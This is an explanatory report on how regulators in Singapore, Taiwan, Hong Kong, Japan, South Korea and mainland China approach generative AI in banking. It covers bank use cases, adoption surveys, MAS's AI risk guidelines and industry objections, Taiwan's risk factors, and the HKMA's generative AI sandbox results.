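# How East Asian financial regulators are approaching generative AI in banking

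## Generative AI in banks and how financial regulators set rules

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code. In banking it nearly always means a large language model, a program that learns from a large body of text how to continue a passage plausibly, piece by piece. Few banks build such models. Most buy access to a general-purpose model, which one company builds and many others adapt for different tasks, and connect it to their own documents and systems. Banks in East Asia adopted generative AI quickly between 2024 and 2026, and their regulators had to decide how far rules written for older software would apply to it.

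Six regulators matter most here. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the central bank and also supervises banks, insurers and securities firms. Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission (Taiwan's FSC) supervises the same three industries but is separate from the central bank. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) manages the currency and licenses and examines banks. Japan's Financial Services Agency (Japan's FSA) is the government agency that oversees banks, insurers and securities markets. South Korea's Financial Services Commission (Korea's FSC) writes the financial rules, and a sister body checks that firms follow them. In mainland China, the National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), created in 2023, supervises banks and insurers.

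Singapore is in South-East Asia, but it belongs in the comparison because much of the region's guidance started there. In *Potential risks and supervision trends in the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), Taiwan's central bank described a November 2023 white paper from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) as the world's first guidance on generative AI in finance.

### What banks use it for

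An internal document assistant answers employees' questions about the bank's own procedures. When a clerk asks how an heir closes a dead customer's account, for example, the system searches the manuals and passes the relevant pages to the model, which writes an answer and cites its source. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. MUFG Bank, one of Japan's largest, extended a procedure-search tool to about 20,000 users, including every domestic branch, from 10 March 2026, as AI News NQ Analysis reported in *Generative AI "Internal AI Procedure Navigator" Expanded to All Domestic Branches* (2026). The stakes are modest because the clerk can check the manual, but the answers are only as accurate as the manuals. *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026), a discussion paper from Japan's FSA, draws on a late-2024 survey of 130 financial firms and later meetings with the industry. It reports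 one firm's complaint that the method did not improve accuracy because superseded rules were still in the database.

A credit memo is an internal document in which a loan officer describes a borrower's finances and recommends for or against a loan. Several Japanese institutions told the FSA that they have a model write the first draft from earlier memos and related documents, which saves time and may improve quality. Some also use a model to review finished memos. Most require a person in the process because the memo informs a decision that greatly affects the borrower.

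When a customer chatbot gives a wrong answer, no employee checks it before the customer relies on it. In June 2025 Japanese banks still offered few such services directly to customers, according to the Japanese Bankers Association's *全国銀行協会 説明資料* (2025). More commonly, the model suggested replies to call-centre staff, which firms told the FSA helps new recruits much more than experienced ones. That caution has started to ease. One Japanese firm launched an avatar in August 2025 that handles enquiries and changes of address. In the same month HSBC (2025) announced that it had finished internal trials of real-time customer conversations in Hong Kong. By September 2026 Korean banks were moving from text chat to voice, with the system bringing up the screen a caller needs during the call, according to 류's *은행 AI 상담, 전화·화면으로…'멀티모달 금융창구' 경쟁* (2026).

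### How many banks use it

Japan has the clearest figures on how many financial institutions use generative AI. In 2026, the Bank of Japan surveyed 150 of the institutions it deals with and found that 79.3% were using the technology and another 11.3% were running trials, according to *Financial AI in-house* (Yokota, 2026). In its survey of April and May 2024, about 30% were using it, and about 60% were either using or trying it. The two samples may differ, but the increase is too large for that to explain much of it. These figures don't measure how extensively institutions use the technology, since a bank that only summarises meetings with it counts as a user. Most respondents in 2026 called it usable but in need of improvement in all areas, according to Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI*.

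Surveys in Hong Kong and Taiwan measured different things from Japan's. The Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research reported in April 2025 that 75% of the institutions it surveyed were using generative AI, piloting or designing uses, or exploring where to invest. According to Fintech News Hong Kong, the institute expected this to reach 87% within three to five years. Because the 75% includes institutions that were only exploring, it is not comparable with Japan's 79.3%. Taiwan's FSC found in May 2023 that 63 of 175 institutions used AI of any kind, and that most were still only evaluating generative AI. The 2023 figures give a baseline but don't show use in 2026.

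The figures for mainland China come from the banks themselves, each of which chose what to count and had an interest in reporting a large total. China Construction Bank reported more than 100,000 visits a day to its AI assistant at the end of 2025. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China counted over 500 AI applications in more than 30 business areas, and China Merchants Bank counted 856 uses of large models, as 经济参考报 reported in *AI从“技术选项”变“生存刚需” 银行业竞速与合规并行* (2026).

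A 2026 survey by Finastra, a British banking software company, covered 1,509 managers and executives in 11 markets, including Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, according to The Asset. Only 2% of institutions neither used AI nor planned to, but the question covered all kinds of AI. The same survey ranked Japan as a laggard, according to finews.asia's *Finastra*, so the result depends heavily on the questions asked.

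### Why older rules fit badly

Banks have used statistical models for decades, for example to score loan applicants, and the rules for them were designed for models of this kind. A scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number, and the same inputs always produce the same score. The bank knows which loan records the model was trained on, and after a few years it can compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

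A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the software usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from a set of likely candidates. A tester therefore has to repeat a question many times to estimate how often the model gets it wrong. Errors are also harder to define in a two-page memo than in a prediction of default. Firms told the FSA that there is no settled way to measure the performance of generative AI, and that without one they cannot compare suppliers systematically.

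Generative AI can invent statements, which practitioners call hallucinations. These read as fluently as accurate statements, so a made-up profit figure in a credit memo looks like every other figure on the page. A reviewer who has read fifty good drafts will be slower to check the next one.

Developers of general-purpose models seldom disclose their training data in detail, so a bank cannot search it for bias, copyrighted material or outdated facts. The FSA considers unfair treatment relatively unlikely to originate in a general-purpose model itself, and points to the bank's own prompts and reference data as possible causes. That seems plausible, since such a model is not trained specifically on one lender's past rejections. But the bank cannot confirm it by inspecting the training data and can only test the model's outputs.

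Suppliers often release new versions of their models, sometimes without notice, so the version that passed a bank's tests may not be the one that later answers its customers. One firm warned the FSA that when something goes wrong, the difficulty of testing also makes it hard to find the cause and work out who was responsible.

Some firms think their existing rules on information handling are mostly sufficient. The FSA argues that it would be inappropriate to demand an AI that never makes mistakes, since people make them too. This argument is persuasive for the document assistant but weaker for a chatbot, because a single fault can reach every customer who asks the same question before anyone notices.

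### Who checks inside the bank

Banks normally have three lines of defence against risk. For the credit-memo drafter, the first is the business unit, here the lending department, which owns the risk. It decides what the tool is for, tells loan officers to check the drafts, and is usually the first to see errors in them. The second is risk and compliance staff, who do not report to the head of lending. They set limits, challenge the department's assumptions and can refuse approval. The third is internal audit, which later examines whether both groups did their jobs. The board of directors decides how much risk the bank will accept and answers to the regulator for the whole arrangement.

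Generative AI makes it harder to keep risk staff separate from business units. At the FSA's industry meetings in 2025, one firm said it brings risk staff into projects from the first day because the technology moves too fast for a review at the end. It was still asking how sharply to separate the two groups. Separation matters because people who help design a tool are badly placed to reject it. Another firm divides the work by risk materiality, meaning how much harm a use could do. Staff clear low-risk internal uses themselves with a checklist, and a specialist team examines anything customer-facing before launch.

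Model risk management is how banks list, test, approve and monitor the models they rely on. A bank keeps an inventory of the important models in use, grades each by the damage it could do, has someone other than the developer test it, records its assumptions and limits, and watches its performance after launch. Japan's FSA published principles for this in November 2021, before generative AI reached most banks. The process still works in outline, but the inventory is one of the first parts to fail, because one general-purpose model can serve thousands of employees for purposes nobody listed. In the FSA's 2024 survey, 71.1% of the firms that answered the question on access let ordinary staff use generative AI widely.

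Outsourcing rules generally let a bank hand work to another company but keep the bank responsible for it. The bank must investigate a supplier before signing, write security and data terms into the contract, monitor the service, and have an exit plan in case the supplier fails. Generative AI requires additional contract terms. In Japan, a bank that enters customers' personal data into an outside service normally has to manage the supplier as a contractor entrusted with that data, and confirm that the supplier will not train its models on it without instructions. Individual banks' contracts cannot fix a further problem that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, raised in 2024. If many banks depend on the same few suppliers, one failure could spread through the financial system.

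### From statute to sandbox

Rules for banks take several forms, which differ mainly in what happens to a bank that ignores them. A statute has the highest legal authority. A legislature passes it, courts enforce it, and it usually applies far beyond banking, as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does, but it is slow to write and amend. A regulator can issue a binding notice more quickly under powers granted by statute, and a breach can bring penalties. South Korea's network separation rule, a binding requirement set by the financial regulator, obliges financial firms to keep internal systems apart from the internet.

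Supervisory guidance sets out in writing what the regulator expects. It is not law, but the regulator takes it into account when inspecting and rating banks. A discussion paper is less binding. Japan's FSA states that its own paper neither describes what its supervisors look for nor requires particular measures. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which banks test a product and get the regulator's feedback before launch. It is the least binding approach because participation is voluntary, though participating banks may face closer questioning than they would elsewhere.

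Banks must obey laws on privacy, lending and the sale of investments whatever technology they use, even where there are no AI-specific rules. This is partly why a regulator can choose lighter measures for AI without leaving a gap in regulation. Japan's FSA plans to revise principles and guidelines before turning to legislation, in line with a government policy of legislating only where voluntary efforts are not enough.

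Banking law typically requires banks to manage their risks soundly, and supervisors fill in the detail through guidance. This guidance changes what banks do mainly through inspection. The HKMA, for example, combines on-site examinations with reviews of new or riskier activities, according to its *Banking Stability*. A supervisor who finds a bank well short of published expectations can lower its rating, demand a plan to fix the problems or object to a new product.

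Guidance also becomes part of rules that are easier to enforce. Taiwan's FSC asked industry associations to write AI rules based on its guidelines or to add the ideas to their existing rules. In Japan, many firms told the FSA that they had consulted the government's non-binding April 2024 AI guidelines for business when drafting their internal policies. Once a principle is in a bank's policy, internal auditors can check whether staff follow it.

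There is little hard evidence of the effect. Every retail bank in Hong Kong now uses compliance technology, and the HKMA's *Transformation of Hong Kong’s Banking Sector under “Fintech 2025”* (2025) partly credits the regulator's practice guides and videos. But the HKMA is judging its own work, and the banks had their own reasons to automate compliance. The HKMA also completed an assessment of banks' current and planned use of financial technology in June 2022, according to its *Fintech Adoption* (2025), and banks that expect such questions from their supervisor have good reason to prepare answers.

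The influence can increase the use of AI as well as reduce it. Many Japanese firms told the FSA that doubts about risk and regulation made them hesitate, and many asked it to clarify how existing rules apply. In response, the FSA promised safe harbours, meaning conduct that firms can be confident it will accept, and warned of "the risk of not taking on the challenge".

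## Singapore and Taiwan: written guidelines for every stage of AI use

Singapore and Taiwan have both issued guidelines for firms that cover every use of AI, from planning a system to monitoring it in service. The guidelines are not law, and they call for more effort where the risk is higher. Taiwan's FSC issued its guidelines in June 2024. Singapore's MAS issued its own on 7 October 2026, nearly eight years after its first AI principles. Firms have until October 2027 to meet the first part of the MAS guidelines.

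Both regulators present their guidelines as a way for firms to adopt AI safely. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS cited both the need to manage AI's risks and the benefits firms stand to gain from it. Taiwan's FSC wanted to encourage firms to adopt AI while controlling the risks.

The practical reason to cover every use of AI, rather than only a list of dangerous ones, is that lists go out of date. A tool that summarises market research in January may be summarising loan files by June, and the regulator would not know. If the expectations cover every use, the bank has to sort its uses by risk, and a supervisor can ask to see how it did so. But the bank must then look at every use, including hundreds that turn out not to matter. Much of the industry's argument with MAS was about this extra work.

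### From principles to guidelines in Singapore

In November 2018 MAS published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for firms that use AI or data analytics in their decisions. One principle holds that decisions made with AI should meet at least the same ethical standard as decisions made by people, which is hard to audit. MAS spent the next few years working with the industry on ways to test systems against the principles, in a project called Veritas. A second industry group, Project MindForge, took up generative AI and produced the white paper of November 2023.

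In mid-2024 MAS reviewed how banks were managing AI, and on 5 December 2024 it published the good practices it had found, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024). Some banks had updated their existing risk policies to cover AI, and some had set up forums where different departments oversaw it together. MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) follows the order in which a bank would do the work, from finding the AI in use, listing it and grading it by risk to controlling how staff build, test, launch and change it. It has separate sections on generative AI and third-party AI. Banks in the review were already grading AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they relied on it, and the draft guidelines used the same three measures a year later.

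MAS based these expectations on what some banks were already doing, which is a good reason to think that large banks can meet them. It is less clear that a small payment company can, since MAS had reviewed only banks.

MAS published the draft on 13 November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. Its announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), named four subjects: oversight of AI risk, the systems and procedures for managing it, controls over the AI life cycle, and the capabilities and capacity a firm needs. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* noted that MAS meant the guidelines to complement the 2018 FEAT principles. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* judged the draft generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act but expected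 its detailed controls to require major compliance work.

On 20 March 2026, before issuing its final rules, MAS published a toolkit developed by a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Its main part is a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice, with case studies from participating firms. It covers traditional AI, generative AI and AI agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Four days later, a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore added its own handbook on guardrails for generative AI. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* notes that MAS was still reviewing responses to its draft rules at the time.

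That order helped firms, because they could see worked cases before they had to follow the text. It also means the 24 firms described a way of working that suits firms like themselves, and a smaller institution will have to decide how much of it to leave out.

### Who must follow them, and by when

The final guidelines apply to all types of financial institutions and all types of AI, and they expressly include generative tools and agents. According to Digital Policy Alert, they apply at group level, so a bank headquartered in Singapore has to consider them beyond its local branches.

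MAS guidelines, unlike its notices, are not legally binding, but MAS may take a firm's failure to follow them into account when it assesses how risky the firm is. In 2023, after repeated failures in the digital services of DBS, the country's largest bank, MAS required the bank to hold more capital against operational risk and later barred it from non-essential technology changes for six months. The case did not involve AI, but it shows what MAS can do when it finds a bank's risk management inadequate.

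MAS split the timetable in two. Tan reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, the 2027 requirements cover oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 requirements cover life cycle controls and capability. The draft covered the same four subjects in the same order, but the section numbers have since moved up by one. Comments on the draft cite the old numbers, so the table gives both.

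| Subject | Section in the November 2025 draft | Section in the October 2026 guidelines | When MAS expects firms to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by the board and senior management | 2 | 3 | From 7 October 2027 |
| Systems and procedures for managing AI risk | 3 | 4 | From 7 October 2027 |
| Controls over the AI life cycle | 4 | 5 | By 7 October 2028 |
| Capabilities and capacity | 5 | 6 | By 7 October 2028 |

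### Listing and grading AI uses

Two parts of the draft do most of the work of making the controls proportionate: the inventory and the test of risk materiality.

The draft asked each firm to define AI, apply that definition in every business area, and make a control function, whose staff are independent of the business units, responsible for identifying where AI is used. The firm would then keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory of all its AI usage. Because employees can put a general-purpose model to new uses without telling anybody, the firm has to rely partly on what they declare and partly on software that detects AI tools on its network.

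Next the firm grades each use. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* lists the draft's three measures as impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is the harm a failure could do to customers, the firm or others. Complexity is how hard the system is to understand and predict. Reliance is how much the firm depends on the output, which falls if a person checks it properly or if staff could do the job another way. Uses with higher grades get fuller testing, closer monitoring and more documentation.

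The draft would have left some uses almost entirely outside this process. For AI that is not an integrated part of a business process, such as a tool for summarising research papers, an annex seemed to require only basic policies on how staff may use it. A footnote classed high-risk uses as integrated in any case and suggested looking for them in critical business lines and regulated activities.

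### The industry's objections

The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body of about 150 banks, asset managers, law firms and other companies, sent MAS a response on 30 January 2026 that strongly supported the general approach (ASIFMA, 2026). Several of its objections are sound, although its members would pay for the controls and it therefore had an interest in keeping them light.

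The broadest objection was that the draft promised proportionality but applied it unevenly. ASIFMA thought a firm might have to put full governance around a low-impact internal tool, such as one that detects anomalies in data. It asked MAS to build proportionality into each of the life cycle controls, since some paragraphs read like strict requirements whatever the risk. It also wanted documentation to be optional when a firm selects AI for a low-risk use. Finally, it complained that the draft used "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably. The distinction matters because a bank may use one general-purpose model for both its canteen menu and its loan files. Both uses would get the same controls if the bank rated the model's risk rather than the risk of each use.

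By the same reasoning, ASIFMA argued that a simple model can do serious harm if it decides something important about a client, while a very complicated one can be harmless if it only helps staff find documents. Most of its members therefore wanted impact and reliance to decide the grade, with complexity and novelty as secondary factors that could adjust it. They added that the draft classed all AI agents as complex, so complexity scores could not be used to distinguish dangerous agents from trivial ones.

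Risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. Complexity is a rough guide to the likelihood of failure, or at least to the chance that nobody notices one. Errors in a memo are harder to catch than errors in a scorecard, so complexity separates generative AI from older models, even though it is nearly useless for ranking generative tools against each other. ASIFMA's proposal to keep complexity as an adjusting factor seems about right, because it uses complexity to distinguish generative AI from older models.

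Kept in that secondary role, complexity would raise the grade of a language-model tool without settling it.

The inventory drew the most practical complaints. ASIFMA said that recording every use, model and third-party feature in full detail would be an immense burden and would put firms off new uses altogether. It proposed a full entry for higher-risk uses and a minimal one for the rest, as in MAS's existing registers for outsourcing and technology risk. It also raised questions that any bank would have to answer immediately: whether uses that the annex excludes still go in the inventory, whether ten agents running on one system are one entry or ten, and whether a global platform counts when only a few clients booked in Singapore use it.

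China Merchants Bank counted 856 uses of large models. If a bank with that many spent half a day on each entry, its first list would take 428 working days, or nearly two years of one person's time. A large bank can manage that. Keeping the list accurate is harder, because staff find new uses and suppliers add AI features to software the bank already has. A short entry for low-risk uses would help with both, and it would not weaken the guidelines much, since the list is meant to ensure that someone has looked at each use.

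ASIFMA was less consistent about how much detail it wanted. It asked MAS what "materially dependent" on AI meant, but warned against defining the threshold too tightly. It also asked about an optional template for the inventory, but said its members disagreed on whether they wanted one. Firms ask any regulator that writes principles for both detail and flexibility, because they want room to decide and assurance that they have decided correctly.

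The draft expected firms to be able to reproduce results. ASIFMA called that unrealistic even for conventional machine learning, and suggested that firms should instead be able to reproduce the method and show an auditor how they tested the system. This is surely a more sensible standard for a language model, which gives varying answers to the same question. ASIFMA also wanted firms to be free to move small pilots into deployment before they had finished evaluation and testing. That is reasonable for a tool that drafts meeting notes, but with one that drafts credit memos, firms would be learning about its errors from real loans.

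### What MAS changed

MAS's clearest concession was to give firms more time. The draft proposed a single 12-month transition. ASIFMA did not object to 12 months if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but it recommended a longer or phased timetable, with more time for the inventory, life cycle management and third-party governance. The final guidelines give firms 24 months for the life cycle controls. The inventory was in the draft's section on systems and procedures, and if it is still there, firms must have it ready within the first 12 months. That order makes sense because a bank must list its AI uses and grade their risks before it can match its controls to them.

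MAS did not narrow the scope as much as ASIFMA wanted. The guidelines still cover all institutions and all AI technologies, and they include AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported. Proportionality did become more prominent. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists risk-proportionate application as one of four key expectations, alongside oversight, risk management across the life cycle and management of third-party AI. MAS said that respondents had strongly supported a principles-based and proportionate approach. ASIFMA did, but it complained that the draft did not follow that approach closely enough.

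The four headline expectations do not settle the dispute over complexity or the length of an inventory entry. In general, MAS expects each firm to work out how best to meet them, given the nature and scale of its AI use. A bank that built its scoring on the draft should check that scoring against Section 4 of the final text well before October 2027. ASIFMA had also asked for more guidance on systems in which several agents work together. MAS has put off the detail on agents and will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

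The draft let branches and subsidiaries use their parent company's framework for managing AI risk, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. This matters particularly to foreign banks. ASIFMA asked MAS to confirm it and to accept an inventory of AI tools that head office keeps for the whole group. Without a shared inventory, a bank with offices in six Asian cities could end up with six lists of the same tools.

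### Taiwan's principles and guidelines

Taiwan's FSC moved from principles to guidelines in eight months. In October 2023 it published six core principles for the use of AI in finance, with eight supporting policies. Under the principles, firms should establish governance and accountability, respect fairness and human-centred values, protect privacy and customers' rights, keep systems robust and secure, be transparent and able to explain their systems, and promote sustainable development. The last principle, which covers matters such as AI's energy use and its effect on employees, has no counterpart in Singapore's FEAT principles.

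The June 2024 guidelines have a general chapter and one chapter for each of six principles. The general chapter defines AI and generative AI, sets out how to assess risk, and covers the supervision of outside suppliers. It also divides the life of a system into four stages: planning and design, data collection and input, model building and validation, and deployment and monitoring. Each of the other chapters explains the purpose and main concepts of its principle, then suggests measures for applying it. Fairness, for example, concerns both the people who choose the data and those who monitor the results after launch, and a bank can assign each team the relevant measures.

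To judge the risk of a particular system, a firm considers six factors:

- whether the system serves customers directly or has a major effect on operations
- how much personal data it uses
- how far it makes decisions by itself
- how complex it is
- how deeply and widely it affects the people concerned
- how complete the remedies are when something goes wrong

Taiwan's factors overlap with Singapore's three measures. Taiwan's autonomy factor is close to Singapore's reliance measure, and both regulators include complexity, which is slight evidence against ASIFMA's remark that regulators around the world are giving it less weight. Only Taiwan treats personal data and remedies as separate factors. The remedies factor is a useful addition because a wrong decision does less harm if the customer can easily challenge it. Taiwan's FSC lets each firm decide how to weight the factors.

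Taiwan's guidelines have less legal force than Singapore's. They are administrative guidance, which Taiwan's Administrative Procedure Act defines as advice without legal compulsion. If a recipient clearly refuses the guidance, the act requires the agency to stop and forbids it from treating the recipient worse for refusing. MAS, by contrast, may count a departure from its guidelines against a firm. In practice, few Taiwanese banks would want to refuse the guidance, because they need the same regulator's approval for new business and because banking law separately requires them to have sound internal controls.

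The bankers' association, one of the industry bodies that Taiwan's FSC asked to write AI rules, has issued operating rules that banks write into their internal procedures. In Singapore, MAS wrote the expectations and firms wrote a voluntary manual for meeting them. In Taiwan, the regulator's document is voluntary, and the industry's rules are closer to a bank's daily obligations. The risk in Taiwan's arrangement is that an association will tend to set rules that most of its members can already meet.

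Taiwan's legislature passed a general AI statute, the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, in December 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act sets principles and assigns tasks to government bodies, but imposes no fines on companies. The digital affairs ministry is to develop a framework for classifying AI by risk, and each sector's regulator is to manage AI in its own field under that framework. The act's principles, which include privacy, security, transparency, fairness and accountability, largely match those that Taiwan's FSC adopted in 2023, so banks should not have to undo anything. The FSC, however, will have to fit its six factors to the national classification, and may have to revise the June 2024 text or replace parts of it with binding rules.

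### A summariser and a credit-memo drafter

Two tools show how the grading works. One summarises long documents for staff, and the other drafts a credit memo, which a loan officer corrects and signs. Both may run on the same general-purpose model.

Suppose a bank in Singapore scores each use from 1 to 3 on the draft's three measures. The scores below are illustrative. A conventional scorecard that automatically approves or rejects small loans is included for comparison.

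| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total | Total without complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summariser | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Credit-memo drafter | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Automatic loan scorecard | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The summariser ranks last and the drafter well above it, whether or not complexity is counted. Counting complexity changes the order of the drafter and the scorecard. Reasonable people could disagree about which of those two deserves more attention, because the scorecard makes decisions without a person but the bank has years of data on how good those decisions are.

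How the bank combines the scores matters more. Many risk departments grade a tool by its highest single score, reasoning that one serious weakness is enough to justify a high grade. Under that rule the summariser gets a 3, the same as the drafter, only because it runs on a language model. Every generative tool in the bank would then be high-risk, and even trivial tools would need full governance, as ASIFMA fears. Adding up the scores, or letting complexity raise a grade by at most one step, would mostly avoid this.

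In Taiwan the same bank would go through the six factors.

| Factor | Internal summariser | Credit-memo drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Serves customers or has a major effect on operations | No | Not customer-facing, but part of lending |
| Personal data | Depends on what staff upload | Heavy for individual borrowers |
| Autonomy | Low | Low, provided the officer really checks the draft |
| Complexity | High | High |
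| Effect on the people concerned | Slight, mostly on staff | Serious for a borrower whom the bank turns down |
| Remedies | The reader can open the original | The borrower may not know that a model wrote the draft |

The drafter again ranks higher. A summariser that staff use on customer complaints or medical claims handles a great deal of personal data, which Singapore's three measures may not fully reflect. Under Taiwan's factors, the personal data alone could move it up a grade, even if nobody relies on the summaries for a decision.

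The summariser's grade depends on how it is used in Singapore too. If an analyst uses it now and then on research papers, it resembles the annex's example of AI outside any business process, and basic rules for staff would probably be enough. Once the lending department pastes its summaries of company accounts into loan files, the same software is part of a business process and close to a regulated activity. ASIFMA found the exclusion of research summaries unclear and suggested asking whether a tool can generate content for clients. That question would help, but it would miss the lending case because the loan file never leaves the bank.

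The bank would want someone outside the lending department to test the drafter on past cases, count the invented or missing figures, and repeat the count whenever the supplier changes the model. The summariser would need only an inventory entry, a named owner and an occasional check of a sample of its output. In Singapore, the bank should grade both tools by October 2027 and have the drafter's full controls working a year later. Taiwan's guidelines set no such dates.

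## Hong Kong and Japan: supervised trials and clarified existing rules

The HKMA and Japan's FSA have written less than MAS about how banks should manage generative AI. Both had general rules before banks began using the technology, and both chose to learn from banks' early attempts before deciding whether those rules needed more detail. The HKMA relies on a sandbox, while Japan's FSA holds discussions with firms, publishes what it hears, and explains how existing law applies to the cases firms raise.

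### Why the regulators wanted to learn first

The HKMA invited banks to apply to its sandbox in a letter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2024). Banks would run trials, the HKMA would share good practices from the results, and it would then consider whether banks needed more supervisory guidance. In *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium*, Chu (2025) called the sandbox "an academy for the future of banking", though she was promoting her own regulator's project as the HKMA's director of banking supervision.

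The case is reasonable because a regulator that writes detailed rules before anyone has seen the tools fail has to guess how they will fail. MAS also looked at banks' practices first, but then drafted expectations for every firm, while the HKMA ran more trials.

Japan's FSA compares AI to the internet to support its warning about the risk of not taking on the challenge. When the internet opened to business some thirty years ago, slow connections, weak security and fraud made online finance hard to imagine, but it is now central to the industry. The FSA argues that if AI follows the same path, a firm that holds back may eventually be unable to offer good services. Small institutions could gain a lot, since they can use a ready-made model without collecting training data or hiring many specialists. The FSA also cites a government finding that people in Japan are markedly less likely than people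 elsewhere to think current laws let them use AI safely.

The comparison with the internet is weak evidence because the internet is an example of a technology that succeeded. A bank that falls behind its competitors bears most of the harm itself, so it already has a motive to keep up, whereas customers bear part of the harm from a faulty chatbot. The argument is much stronger when a bank shelves a useful tool because it fears how the FSA will react to a mistake, since only the FSA can remove that fear.

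It has tried to do so by promising to seek solutions through dialogue when problems arise in innovative work, and to avoid a response that makes firms excessively timid. Banks won't know how far they can rely on this promise about enforcement until one of them has a serious failure.

### Hong Kong's principles

The HKMA issued two circulars on AI in November 2019, three years before generative AI became widely available. The first, dated 1 November, set out high-level principles for managing the risks of AI, which the HKMA promised to review regularly and supplement with guidance where necessary. The second, dated 5 November, dealt with consumer protection when banks use big data and AI. Its principles cover four areas: governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy and protection.

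The HKMA extended the consumer principles to generative AI on 19 August 2024, in *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It reasoned that generative AI carries much the same kinds of risk as earlier AI, but that invented answers and unexplainable outputs could hurt customers more. The additional principles apply to customer-facing uses, such as chatbots, targeted marketing, tailored products and robo-advisers (programs that recommend investments). An assistant that searches staff manuals is clearly outside that scope. The credit-memo drafter is harder to place, because the memo affects the borrower, who never sees it.

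The HKMA wants boards to remain accountable and banks to define what each tool is for, to prevent its use in areas the bank did not intend. It expects models to give customers "objective, consistent, ethical and fair outcomes", and suggests anonymising some kinds of data, using datasets that represent the population, and correcting for bias during testing. Consistency is hard to require of a language model because its answers vary. A sensible reading is that the substance, such as the fee quoted, must match, while the wording may vary.

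A bank should tell customers that it is using generative AI, what it uses the model for, and what the model's limitations are. A notice at the top of a chat window covers the first two. Explaining the limitations takes more work, because a warning that "answers may be inaccurate" gives customers little idea of which answers to check.

The HKMA also expects banks to follow the privacy commissioner's AI guidance of August 2021 and June 2024, and encourages them to use AI to protect customers, for instance by spotting vulnerable ones. The circular is supervisory guidance, worded mostly as expectations, although Mayer Brown's *HKMA Enhanced Consumer Protection in the Use of GenAI by Authorized Institutions* (2024) describes the HKMA as having "imposed" the additional principles. The circular has no transition period, so banks had to take it into account at once.

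The HKMA had launched the sandbox six days earlier, on 13 August 2024. It set out its expectations on customer matters in advance and used the trials to learn about the engineering and the controls.

### How the sandbox works

The HKMA runs the sandbox with Cyberport, a government-owned technology campus that has a supercomputing centre. A bank's application includes a design, a list of the models it might use, a preliminary risk assessment, a timetable and details of its technology partners. Applications for the first cohort closed on 15 November 2024, and selected projects had six months to finish. Participants sent in regular progress reports and a final report.

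The HKMA ranks applications by how innovative and complex they are, how much they could contribute to the industry, and how fairly they would use the shared computing power. Its *Arrangement for the Second Cohort of Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2025) added that every project should include some work on AI safety, such as detecting bias or monitoring outputs. The HKMA would also prioritize projects that test many ways of reducing risk over "simpler or commonly adopted cases", from which it expected to learn less.

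The sandbox's selection rule is good for finding new techniques, but the tools most banks use, such as document summarisers and search assistants, are the least likely to get a place. The sandbox therefore produces less evidence about them.

A selected bank sends its data to Cyberport through a secure channel. The HKMA strongly encourages banks to mask the data first or replace sensitive items with tokens, so that a customer's account number becomes a meaningless code whose key stays outside the model. The bank then builds and tests its tool on Cyberport's computers, and HKMA supervisors comment along the way, so the bank learns of their concerns before any customer sees the tool.

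Admission to the trial does not mean that the HKMA endorses the product. A bank that wants to launch it afterwards must still go through its usual procedures for adopting new technology.

### What the first cohort reported

The first cohort included 15 uses chosen from more than 40 submissions, and involved 10 banks and four technology partners. It started in early 2025 and ended on 31 October 2025, when the HKMA published *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry*. Banks tested tools for tasks including credit approval, customer checks, detecting fake videos, answering customers' questions and drafting suspicious transaction reports, which they file with the authorities when they suspect money laundering.

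The report's efficiency figures attracted most of the attention. They come from the participating banks, and the HKMA did not publish the number of cases or staff that any of them were based on.

| Reported result | What it measures | Baseline | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–80% less time on suspicious transaction reports and case narratives | Preparation time | Not stated, presumably the bank's earlier process | Whether the reports were as accurate |
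| Memo processing cut from one day to about five minutes | Processing time | The earlier time of one day | Whether five minutes includes a person's check |
| 60% less time to produce "high-quality outputs" | Production time | Manual methods | Who judged the quality, and how |
| 100% of case narratives analysed | Coverage | Sampling a fraction of cases | How often the analysis was right |
| 86% of outputs rated favourably | Users' opinions | None | Errors that users did not notice |
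| Over 70% of credit assessment outputs rated valuable references | Users' opinions | None | Effect on lending decisions |

The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks* describes the 60% figure as time saved on risk assessment reports, which is more specific than the HKMA's wording.

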